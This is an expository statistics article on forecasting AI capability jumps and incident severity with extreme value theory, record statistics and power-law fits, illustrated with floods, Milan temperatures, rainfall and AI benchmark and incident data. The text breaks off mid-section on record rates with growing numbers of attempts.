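# Extreme value statistics, record statistics and power-law fits as tools for forecasting AI capability jumps and incident severity

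## Two forecasting problems: capability jumps and incident severity

Extreme value theory, record statistics and power-law fits are statistical methods for studying very large, rare observations. Engineers, insurers and scientists use them to estimate the size of events that nobody has seen yet, such as the worst flood a dam must withstand. AI poses two similar forecasting problems: how large the next gain in AI systems' abilities will be, and how much harm the worst AI accident or misuse of the coming years will do.

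Companies release new AI models every few months, and now and then a model scores higher than all earlier ones on some test, usually by a little. The first forecasting problem is to estimate how large the next gain could be, and how likely it is to be several times larger than any so far. Forecasters often measure a surprising gain in years of progress at the earlier trend. If a score had been rising ten points a year and a single model adds thirty, the gain equals three years of progress. A gain far above the trend by this measure is called a discontinuity.

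The other problem is forecasting severity, the harm done by one incident, measured in deaths, money or a rating. The severity of the worst AI incident in the next five or ten years depends on how much severity varies between incidents and on exposure, the amount of AI use during which incidents could occur. Suppose, for illustration, that one incident in a thousand kills more than ten people. A year with 500 incidents then has a 39% chance of at least one such disaster, and a year with 5,000 incidents has a chance above 99%, even though the typical incident is no more dangerous.

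New AI models build on old ones, so each capability record is part of a rising trend. Incidents, like floods or car crashes, are mostly separate events, each with its own severity.

### Tails, quantiles and the 100-year flood

A probability distribution gives the chance that a quantity falls in any given range. Its tail contains the largest and rarest values. A quantile is the value below which a given share of observations falls, so 99% of observations fall below the 99% quantile.

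Flood forecasting routinely uses these ideas. The US Geological Survey (USGS) uses the term "100-year flood" for a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. Its size is the 99% quantile of the yearly maximum, and its return period is 100 years, which is one divided by the yearly chance. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that scientists estimate how likely a flood of a given size is from each year's peak flow at a measuring station on the river.

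A "100-year flood" has the same 1% chance of happening every year, as USGS points out, so a town can have two in a row. The name misleads people into expecting one per century. The chance of at least one is about 26% over thirty years and about 63% over a century, so more than a third of centuries have none.

Those figures come from multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding a flood, 0.99 times 0.99 and so on, which is valid only under two assumptions. The first is independence, which means that a flood this year doesn't change next year's chance. The second is stationarity, which means that the distribution stays the same from year to year. Statisticians call observations that meet both assumptions "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Building car parks across a river's catchment breaks stationarity, because rain runs off faster and old measurements understate the new danger.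 A steady change of this kind is called drift.

Hydrologists need at least ten years of measurements to estimate the size of a 100-year flood, and more is better, according to American Rivers' *What is a 100-year Flood?* (2025). But a ten-year series has a 90% chance of containing no 100-year flood. Hydrologists therefore fit a curve to ordinary high water and extend it past the data. All the forecasts of extremes in the following sections extrapolate in a similar way, and how safe this is depends heavily on what kind of tail the quantity's distribution has.

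### Height and wealth

*Distribuciones de probabilidad en las ciencias de la complejidad* (2020), a Spanish-language introduction to probability in complexity science, includes a thought experiment about going out and stopping the first passer-by. That person would quite possibly have at least twice your money, but would not be at least twice your height. If a friend reported meeting someone that tall, you would not believe it. The tallest human on record stood 2.72 metres.

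Height has a thin tail. Most adults are about 180 centimetres tall, as *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes, and the chance of a much larger value falls quickly. Wealth has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger values falls more slowly than an exponential, so a few cases can make up most of the total. City sizes are similar. New York had 8 million inhabitants at the 2000 census, and few American cities come close.

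Forecasters care whether a distribution is heavy-tailed because a single extreme value can then dominate the average. If the tallest human ever recorded joins a hundred people of average height, the group's average height rises by less than a centimetre. If a person with $1 billion joins a hundred people with $100,000 each, the average wealth rises from $100,000 to $10 million, which is far from what anyone in the group has. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, which applies heavy-tailed statistics to attacks, likewise notes that averages under a power law do not represent the whole.

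The past maximum is also a much better guide to the next record when the tail is thin, because the next record will probably be only slightly larger. It may be several times larger if the tail is heavy, and a long quiet period is then weak evidence of safety.

### The three tools

Extreme value theory models the largest values in a sample, using either the maximum of each period, such as yearly flood peaks, or every observation above a high threshold. It estimates how the tail of the distribution continues, including whether it has an upper limit, and from that the size of, say, a 100-year flood. In *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence*, de Carvalho and Richards (2026) trace the theory to the work of Fisher and Tippett in the 1920s and 1930s, and remark that it took nearly a century for serious work connecting it with AI research to begin.

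Record statistics needs less information. A record is an observation larger than all earlier ones in its series, and for some purposes the method needs only a list of which observations were records and when they occurred. It estimates how many records to expect and the likely wait for the next one. Forecasting the size of the next step as well requires knowledge or assumptions about the underlying distribution. The method can also help check stationarity. Records in an unchanging series become rarer as the series lengthens, so a steady pace of records indicates that the underlying distribution is changing.

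A power-law fit estimates one number, the tail exponent alpha, from the sizes of all events above some minimum. The chance of an event exceeding size x is proportional to x to the power minus alpha. If alpha is 2, events above twice a given size are a quarter as frequent, whether that size is small or enormous. This regularity makes it tempting to estimate alpha from common events and use it to extrapolate the chance of an event a thousand times worse.

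However, the regularity has to be real. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and many researchers have taken a roughly straight line as proof of one. *Do wealth distributions follow power laws?* (2013) examines lists of the richest people in the world, the United States, China and Russia, and argues that a complete analysis must also compare the power law with rival distributions. Wealth is the textbook example of a power-law tail, so if wealth data need this check, newer and sparser data need it more.

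### What there is to measure

Most data on AI capability come from benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks on which a model scores between 0% and 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which all good models score near the top. The 100% ceiling also prevents large jumps in score once models do well. If a model scores 90%, its successor can score at most ten points higher, however much better it is.

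To get around this, Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but about 35 on a machine-learning test called WeirdML. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch AI can fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. In late 2025 the fit covered around 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

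The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in 2026 with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a measure with more natural units. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times human professionals on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI agents attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long GPT-5 can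 work unattended. GPT-5's success rate also varied among tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Data on harm come mainly from collections of press reports, and the largest question is what counts as an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm occurs, for example, when a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who used a cloned voice. The database records public allegations without ruling on each one. Examples on its site include a self-driving car that killed a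 pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person.

All of these histories fall short of the hydrologist's ten-year minimum. The ECI series starts in the early 2020s, and METR's time horizons go back to models from 2019. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that the AI Incident Database opened in November 2020 and held just over 300 incidents two years later. Comparing the records by length alone slightly undervalues the incident data, because the database gains many incidents a year while a river yields only one yearly peak. But the extra entries help only if they provide information about the worst cases and if future conditions resemble those that produced them.

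### Conditions for a usable forecast

Whether any of the three tools works on such data depends on three conditions: enough extreme observations, a stable process and a meaningful scale.

A tail fit uses only the largest events, so it relies on far fewer observations than the full dataset contains. If an analyst had kept the top 5% of those first 300 incidents, the whole forecast would have depended on about fifteen. Capability data are even scarcer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's measure with results from 26 AI systems, and only the systems that beat all their predecessors count as records.

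A stable process is hard to find in AI. In TIME magazine, Booth (2026) reported that incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 by October. Wider AI use, more eager journalists or more dangerous systems would each produce such a rise, and each would call for a different forecast. The counts for earlier years also keep changing as the database grows, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

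A trend can serve as the stable quantity if it holds. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with some sign of acceleration from 2024. At that rate, the horizon would have grown about 2.4-fold in the next nine months. It grew about sixfold, according to one of the paper's main authors in METR (2026), who also cautioned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. Anyone who had treated the seven-month trend as fixed would have mistaken ordinary progress at the faster pace for a series of extreme jumps. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

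A meaningful scale is the easiest condition to overlook. Equal steps on the scale should represent equal amounts of whatever the forecaster cares about, or the word "jump" has no clear meaning. Fithian found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A scale also may not track usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

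The choice of scale can even change the kind of tail. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI observed that a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a 20-point gain multiplies the time horizon by about 16. If gains in ECI points had an exponential tail, the same gains expressed as multiples of the time horizon would follow a power law, which has a heavier tail.

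Severity has no natural unit either. Deaths and dollars can each be counted, but a count of deaths leaves out market crashes and wrongful arrests. A rating from one to five can cover all of these incidents, but it has a maximum, so the worst incident on record and one a thousand times worse may both be rated five.

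## What extreme value theory proves and what a tail fit needs

Hydrologists who extend a curve past the highest flood on record need a reason to choose one curve over another. Extreme value theory provides that reason through two theorems, one about the largest value in a block of observations and the other about values above a high threshold. In each case, under fairly weak conditions, the distribution of the extremes approaches a known family of curves, whatever the ordinary values look like, so a forecaster needs to estimate only two or three numbers.

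### The largest value in a block

Take n i.i.d. observations and call the largest M. As n grows, M tends to grow too, so mathematicians rescale it. They subtract a number b and divide by a positive number a, both of which may depend on n. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem applies whenever some choice of a and b makes the distribution of (M − b)/a approach a fixed limit that isn't just a single point. The limit must then be a generalized extreme value distribution, in which the chance of a value no larger than x is

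G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

wherever the square bracket is positive. The number μ sets the location and σ sets the scale. The shape parameter xi, written ξ in formulas, determines the kind of tail. At ξ = 0 the formula turns into exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}.

The theorem is roughly the equivalent for maxima of the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages approach a bell curve for every distribution with a finite variance. But the theorem for maxima only restricts what the limit can be if there is one. Maxima of Poisson-distributed counts, for instance, have no such limit.

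If xi is negative, which statisticians call the Weibull case, the values have an upper bound. For example, the largest of n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 will fall short of 1 by about 1/n. Ten times as many draws shrink that gap by about nine-tenths, but the maximum never exceeds 1.

Xi is zero for the exponential distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). The maximum of n draws stays below x + ln n with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, as n grows. The typical maximum therefore grows like ln n, so ten times as much data adds about 2.3 to it, whatever the starting amount.

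A power law has a positive xi, equal to 1/alpha, and its maxima follow the Fréchet distribution. If the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), the maximum of n independent draws stays below x·n^(1/α) with probability (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−x^(−α)) as n grows. Ten times as much data therefore multiplies the typical maximum by 10^(1/α), or about 4.6 if alpha is 1.5. If AI incident severity had that tail, ten times the exposure would make the typical worst incident nearly five times as severe.

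A distribution can have a heavy tail even when its xi is zero. One example is the lognormal, which describes quantities whose logarithm follows a bell curve. This causes a lot of trouble in practice, because a lognormal can look very much like a power law over the range that most datasets cover.

### Values above a threshold

Keeping one value per block wastes data, since the second-worst flood of a bad year may be larger than the worst flood of most other years. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem makes use of all of them. Choose a threshold u and look only at the observations that exceed it. As u rises, the distribution of the excess X − u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an excess larger than x is

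(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−x/σ) when ξ = 0. If xi is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. Xi is the same number as in the theorem for maxima. According to *Extremes and regular variation* (2020), Pickands showed in 1975 that either limit exists exactly when the other does.

Bücher and Zhou (2018) argue in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* that either method can perform better on i.i.d. data, depending on the distribution. When each observation depends on earlier ones, they prefer thresholds for estimating quantiles and block maxima for estimating return levels. By contrast, many statisticians conclude that thresholds always make better use of the data than block maxima.

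Extrapolation relies on a property called threshold stability. If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, then so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same shape ξ and a new scale σ + ξ(v − u). An analyst can therefore estimate ξ from moderately large events and apply it to larger ones.

The same property shows how differently the tails behave far out. With an exponential tail, events larger than v exceed it by the same average amount, whatever v is. With a power law whose alpha is 1.5, events larger than v have an average size of 3v. If incident deaths followed that law, incidents with more than 10 deaths would average 30, and those with more than 1,000 would average 3,000.

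### From a threshold to a return level

The peaks-over-threshold method follows from this theorem. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) applies it to summer temperatures in Milan, and the paper's numbers illustrate each step.

The first step is to prepare the data and choose a threshold. Padoan and Rizzelli used 3,140 daily maximum temperatures from June to September of 1991 to 2023, and set the threshold at 34 °C, which 169 of them exceeded. Hot days come in runs, so analysts traditionally keep only the peak of each run to make the remaining values closer to independent. Padoan and Rizzelli kept every day and assumed independence for simplicity.

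The next step is to estimate the parameters, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. For Milan it gave a xi of −0.34 and a scale of 1.65, which implies an upper limit of 34 + 1.65/0.34, or about 38.8 °C. The hottest day on record, in August 2003, reached 38.3 °C. The limit is uncertain. Another standard estimator put it at 39.5 °C, and a Bayesian analysis gave a 95% interval from 38.4 to 42.5 °C.

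The analyst then checks the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which sets the sorted observations against the values the fitted distribution predicts. The points should lie near a straight line. Another check repeats the fit at higher thresholds and plots xi, which should stay roughly constant, against the threshold. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, warn that this second plot is hard to read because neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, and that a stable xi does not show that the model fits.

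The last step is extrapolation. If an average year has λ exceedances, the T-year return level is

u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

Milan had about five exceedances per summer, so the temperature that a summer day should exceed about once in 100 summers is roughly 38.3 °C, the same as the 2003 record. If xi is negative, the level rises little even for a very long return period T, but if xi is positive, it grows like a power of T, and the effect of an error in xi grows with it.

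### How high to set the threshold

A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary observations that don't follow the limiting curve. Raising the threshold leaves fewer observations, so the estimate varies more from one sample to the next. In large samples, the standard error of ξ from a maximum likelihood fit is about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of observations above the threshold, so halving the error takes four times as many of them.

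Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and tried most of them on summer rainfall in Padua, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. Methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution chose thresholds from 13.6 mm, with 663 exceedances, to 53.1 mm, with 34. The estimates of xi at those two thresholds were almost the same, 0.08 and 0.09, but the standard error rose from about 0.04 at the low threshold to 0.19 at the high one, which is too large to tell whether the tail has an upper bound. The 139-year record was long enough for the estimated 100-year rainfall levels to agree well by the standards of this field, ranging from 108 to 125 mm.

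No method of choosing a threshold performed best across all the distributions that Belzile and Davison simulated. Most real distributions change gradually from their ordinary range to their tail, so there is no correct threshold. Belzile and Davison recommend at least 20 or so exceedances for any fit, and using a smaller fraction of the data as the sample grows. A fixed rule such as "the top 5%" eventually includes too much of the data.

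### Fitting a power law

Researchers who expect a heavy tail often fit a pure power law instead of the generalized Pareto distribution. Under a pure power law, the chance that an event above the threshold u exceeds x is (x/u)^(−α). This is the generalized Pareto distribution with a positive ξ and the scale fixed at ξu. The fit looks more precise only because the analyst has assumed this link between the scale and ξ, which leaves one parameter to estimate instead of two.

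The standard recipe comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. It begins with the estimate of alpha. If x follows a power law above u, then ln(x/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The maximum likelihood estimate of alpha is therefore one divided by the average of ln(x/u) over the n exceedances:

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

Statisticians know the average of the logarithms, which estimates xi, as the Hill estimator. The standard error of alpha is about α̂/√n.

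Many researchers instead fit a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail exponent of 1.5. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50, while straight-line fits gave 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the width of the histogram bars. The error estimates for the straight-line fits were small even though the fits were far off. The maximum likelihood formula for continuous data can also be far off when applied to whole numbers, such as counts of deaths. It gave 3.46 on simulated whole numbers with the same true exponent. Replacing the threshold u with u − ½ in the formula corrects this well when u is at least about 6.

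The literature uses two conventions for the exponent. If the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−α), the probability density, which measures how likely values near x are, falls as x^(−(α+1)). Clauset and colleagues report the exponent of the density, so a value of 2.5 in their paper corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.5. Confusing the two changes the estimated chance of an event 1,000 times the threshold by a factor of 1,000.

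Alpha also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Events between x and 2x in size have a frequency proportional to x^(−α) and a size proportional to x, so their contribution to the mean is proportional to x^(1−α). If alpha is above 1, each doubling of size contributes less than the one before, and the mean is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. If alpha is 1 or less, each doubling contributes at least as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit and the mean is infinite. Real harms are limited, at most by the number of people alive, so their true mean is finite. But when alpha is 1 or less, that mean depends almost entirely on where the limit lies, and the average of past events is a poor estimate of it.

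A power-law fit also needs a lower cutoff, which serves as the threshold. For every candidate cutoff, Clauset and colleagues fit a power law to the data above it and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit. They keep the cutoff with the smallest distance. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the true cutoff. They suggest at least 50 observations for estimating alpha alone when the cutoff is known.

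The third step tests whether a power law is plausible. The analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and calculates the share that match their own fit worse than the real data match theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this share is 10% or less. Passing is weak evidence in small samples, because data simulated from a lognormal and even an exponential distribution also passed on average with 100 observations or fewer.

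The final step compares the power law with other distributions, especially the lognormal. The analyst calculates how probable the data are under each fitted distribution and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The sign of the logarithm shows which distribution fits better, and a further test shows whether the logarithm is too far from zero to be plausibly due to chance.

Clauset and colleagues applied the recipe to 24 datasets suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the plausibility test. The fortunes of the 400 richest Americans failed it, although the power law still fitted them better than the alternatives. Only one dataset, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, convincingly supported a power law over every rival. The lognormal was the hardest rival to rule out. Clauset and colleagues could do so only for the sizes of web downloads, where the power law also failed.

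Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, point out that the recipe of Clauset and colleagues can reject a power law even for data simulated from one, and propose a simpler rule for the cutoff. Belzile and Davison cite work showing that the recipe's cutoffs tend to be too high. They also show that assuming a pure power law can greatly change a forecast: on the Padua rainfall, the recipe gave a 100-year level of 146 mm, well above all the generalized Pareto results. Other rules, mostly built on the Hill estimator, gave levels from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest figure is plainly wrong, because more than 40 days in those 139 summers had more rain than that.

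### An example with 30 exceedances

Suppose a database holds 30 incidents above some severity threshold, and the estimate of alpha is 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√30, or about 0.27, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 2.04.

The chance that an incident above the threshold is at least 1,000 times the threshold is 1,000^(−1.5), or about 1 in 32,000. At the ends of the interval, it is 1 in 1.3 million and 1 in 800. If another 1,000 incidents exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one is that large is about 3% on the central estimate, but ranges from 0.08% to 73% across the interval.

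The interval for alpha extends below 1, so the mean could be infinite. Clauset and colleagues also give the exact distribution of the estimate for small samples with a fixed cutoff, and using it changes the interval to between 1.01 and 2.08. The mean is finite throughout that interval, but it ranges from 1.9 to 84 times the threshold.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the tail follows a power law. The table compares the power law with a lognormal that an analyst might fit to similar data. The threshold u is the lognormal's 90% quantile. Above u, the average of ln(x/u) is the same for both distributions, so the Hill estimator would give much the same alpha for both.

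| Size relative to the threshold | Chance under the power law | Chance under the lognormal | Expected number among 30 (power law, lognormal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35% | 38% | 10.6, 11.4 |
| 5 times | 8.9% | 7.7% | 2.7, 2.3 |
| 10 times | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.9, 0.5 |
| 100 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 0.03, 0.001 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 330 million | 0.001, almost 0 |

The expected numbers of incidents differ by less than one up to ten times the threshold, where nearly all 30 incidents would lie. At 1,000 times the threshold, the chances differ by a factor of about 10,000. Clauset and colleagues make the same point about earthquakes and meteor impacts, where two distributions may be indistinguishable over the range of the data and still give enormously different forecasts of the largest events. More incidents would help only if some of them were much larger than the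 threshold.

An analyst could avoid assuming a power law by fitting the generalized Pareto distribution to the same 30 incidents. If the estimate of xi were 0.67 (an alpha of 1.5), its standard error would be about 0.30, compared with 0.12 for the Hill estimator. The 95% interval for xi would run from 0.07 to 1.26, and the implied alpha from 0.8 to 14. That range extends from tails with an infinite mean to tails barely heavier than an exponential, but I would trust it more than the narrower Hill interval.

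### Slow convergence and changing processes

Both theorems describe a limit, but neither specifies how quickly the data approach it. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) lists two pitfalls of the generalized Pareto fit. The first is that no result establishes how high the threshold must be for the limit to be a good approximation. The second is that an accurate fit takes a lot of data even above a good threshold.

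Convergence can be very slow. The normal distribution has a xi of zero in the limit, but Belzile and Davison note that fits to normal data give a negative xi at any threshold used in practice. The lognormal also has a xi of zero in the limit, but its effective xi at a finite threshold can be well above that. Belzile and Davison's formula gives 0.53 for the lognormal in the table at the threshold, and 0.20 at 1,000 times the threshold. A forecaster who assumed xi would stay at 0.53 would predict far too many giant events.

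Belzile and Davison accept slow convergence if the fitted curve is good enough at the levels the user cares about. This standard is reasonable for a 100-year flood estimated from a century of data. It is much harder to meet at 1,000 times the threshold with 30 observations, because the data can't test the curve there.

The theorems also assume that the process stays the same, so their guarantees don't apply if it changes. Pooling incidents from different processes can also produce a heavy tail when none of the processes has one. Suppose severities are exponential for each kind of AI system, but the average severity varies from one kind to another. If the reciprocal of that average follows a gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive numbers, the pooled severities exactly follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive xi. The fit would pass goodness-of-fit tests, but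 it would fail as soon as the mix of systems changed.

Statisticians can handle drift by splitting the data into periods that look stable, or by letting the threshold and the parameters vary with time. But each extra parameter needs data, and Belzile and Davison report that methods with a moving threshold usually set it fairly low, at the 80% or 90% quantile, to keep enough observations. Forecasting from a fitted trend also assumes that the trend will continue.

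### Predicting peaks beyond the sample

Padoan and Rizzelli argue that a forecaster should give a probability distribution for the next extreme event, rather than a return level with an error bar. The distribution includes both the randomness of the event and the uncertainty about the tail. In the example with 30 exceedances, putting the best estimate of alpha into the formula gave a chance of 3 in 100,000. Averaging over all plausible values of alpha, starting from a standard neutral prior, raises the chance to about 14 in 100,000, because low values of alpha raise it far more than high values reduce it.

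Padoan and Rizzelli study the size of a future observation given that it exceeds a very high threshold, possibly higher than anything in the sample. They prove that generalized Pareto forecasts approach the true distribution as the sample grows, and that a 95% prediction interval contains that observation about 95% of the time. Unlike the basic theorem, their proof requires the distribution to be smooth, xi to be above −½, and the tail to approach its limit at a controlled rate.

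The theory also limits how far a forecaster can extrapolate. If k observations exceed the threshold and the target event is r times rarer than an exceedance, then for a power-law tail the natural logarithm of r must be small compared with the square root of k. With 30 exceedances, the square root is about 5.5. If alpha is 1.5, an event 1,000 times the threshold is about 32,000 times rarer than an exceedance, and the logarithm of 32,000 is about 10.4. The condition describes what is required as the sample grows, so it sets no sharp boundary for a sample of 30, but the proof clearly does not support a forecast that far out.

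Padoan and Rizzelli forecast Milan's temperature peaks for the five years after 2023. Their point forecasts were about 36.8 °C, with 95% intervals of 35.6 to 37.9 °C under maximum likelihood and 34.6 to 38.9 °C under the Bayesian method. On 12 August 2024 the city reached 36 °C, which is within both intervals. The result is encouraging, but 36 °C is well below the 2003 record, so it tests the forecast only within the range of past data.

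Padoan and Rizzelli's other application is to the stock market, whose calm and turbulent periods mean that daily losses are not i.i.d. They took the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2019, used a standard model of changing volatility to scale each day's loss by the turbulence of the time, and fitted the tail to the scaled losses. The resulting 99% intervals contained all the observed peaks. AI capability data would need similar treatment, with the trend removed before fitting a tail to the jumps, but the Dow Jones series has 8,785 daily observations and each fit used 1,000. The adjustment also affects the estimate of xi, which was about 0.35 for the raw losses over the whole period and about 1, where the mean becomes infinite, for the adjusted losses of the last four years.

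## What the mathematics of records predicts

Capability data contain too few extreme values for most tail fits, but they do include the date of each record. Those dates are useful on their own because the timing of records in an unchanging process follows the same law whatever the distribution of the values.

### How often records fall

Among n i.i.d. observations of a continuous quantity, where ties don't occur, the largest is equally likely to be in any of the n positions. The nth observation is a record if it is the largest so far, so it has a 1/n chance of being a record. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, call this the stick-shuffling argument, because someone who lays out n sticks in random order has a 1/n chance of laying the longest one last. The probability doesn't depend on how the lengths are distributed,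 so it is the same for thin and heavy tails.

The first observation counts as a record by convention. Adding up each observation's chance of being a record gives the expected number of records, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58 for large n. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) gives about 5.2 records in 100 observations, 7.5 in 1,000 and 9.8 in 10,000. The standard deviation is about 1.9 for 100 observations, so three or seven records would be unremarkable. Records are also independent of one another, so a record today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow.

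The waits between records follow from the same argument. Suppose observation N has just set a record. It still stands at a later observation m if the largest of the first m values lies among the first N, which has probability N/m. The record has a 50% chance of surviving until the series has doubled and a 10% chance until it is ten times as long. The mean wait is infinite, because the chances N/m fall too slowly to have a finite sum. The physicist Joachim Krug notes in *Records in a changing world* that records are predictable only with hindsight, since the record before the latest one fell, on average, about halfway through the time up to the latest.

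In a long series, the ratio of one record time to the previous one exceeds r with probability 1/r. The natural logarithm of that ratio follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so over many records the record times, and the waits between them, grow by a factor of about e, or 2.7, per record. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) proves this and gives an intuition for it. A record that 10% of attempts would beat takes ten attempts to beat on average. The new record will fall somewhere in that top 10%, typically around the top 5%, and beating it will take about twenty attempts. Long gaps between records are therefore normal in an unchanging process, and records at regular intervals are evidence that the process is changing. The next section applies this test to AI benchmarks.

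### How far each record goes

The size of the next record depends on the distribution. If the current record is v, the next record is the first observation above v, so its margin is an excess over the threshold v. For a generalized Pareto distribution, threshold stability means that margins shrink as the record rises if xi is negative, stay the same on average if it is zero, and grow if it is positive.

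For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each new record falls at random in the gap between the old record and 1, so the gap halves on average. After ten records, the gap averages about a thousandth.

*Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) attributes the steady margins by which new records beat old ones in exponential data to the distribution's lack of memory. If an observation exceeds a value v, the excess has the same distribution as a fresh observation. This also explains why ten times as much data adds about 2.3 to the typical maximum of an exponential with mean 1, since the extra data brings about 2.3 more records, each raising the maximum by 1 on average.

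Under a power law, the ratio of a new record to the old one has the same distribution for the twentieth record as for the second. The ratio is at least r with probability r^(−α). If α is 1.5, the median record is 1.6 times the previous one, the mean record is three times as large, and about one record in thirty is at least ten times as large. Absolute margins therefore tend to grow, even when the underlying process isn't changing. For this reason, Fischer, Bador and colleagues warn climate scientists not to treat the size of record margins as a simple measure of climate change.

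Many datasets mix several kinds of event. Fischer, Bador and colleagues give the example of rainfall from thunderstorms, which may have a heavy tail, and from weather fronts, which may have a light one. In a stable climate, the thunderstorms eventually set nearly all the records. If thunderstorms supply a tenth of the observations, new records arrive as slowly as in a series a tenth as long. AI incidents are a similar mixture, so the kind with the heaviest tail would eventually set the severity records, even if it is uncommon.

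### What survives a change of scale

Taking the logarithm of every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, does not change the order of the scores, so the same observations are records on the same dates. This is why *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) could compare the timing of records in sports, video games, bacterial evolution and technology.

Record sizes depend on the scale of measurement. A change of scale can turn an exponential tail into a power law, as in the example of ECI points and time horizons, or into a bounded tail. For instance, if x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, then 1 − e^(−x) is uniform between 0 and 1. The same data can therefore show steady, growing or shrinking steps. Any claim that AI capability is advancing in larger and larger jumps depends on the choice of scale, and a later section covers the dispute over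 that choice.

Rounding is an exception to the rule about dates, because it turns small improvements into ties. Wergen calculates the effect for different tails. If an analyst rounds exponential data to steps as large as the mean, about 37% of the later records disappear. With a bounded distribution, records stop once an observation reaches the highest step. With a power law, rounding hardly matters in the long run. US weather stations recorded temperatures in whole degrees Fahrenheit, and Wergen warns that the rounding could hide the effect of global warming on the number of records.

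### More attempts

Olympic athletes break records far more often than the 1/n law predicts. In 1975 the statistician Mark Yang considered the possibility that the growing number of competitors was responsible. Krug describes the model. At each step n there are Nₙ attempts, all drawn from the same distribution. Every attempt so far is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that step n brings a new record is its share of all attempts:

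Nₙ / (N₁ + N₂ + ... + Nₙ)

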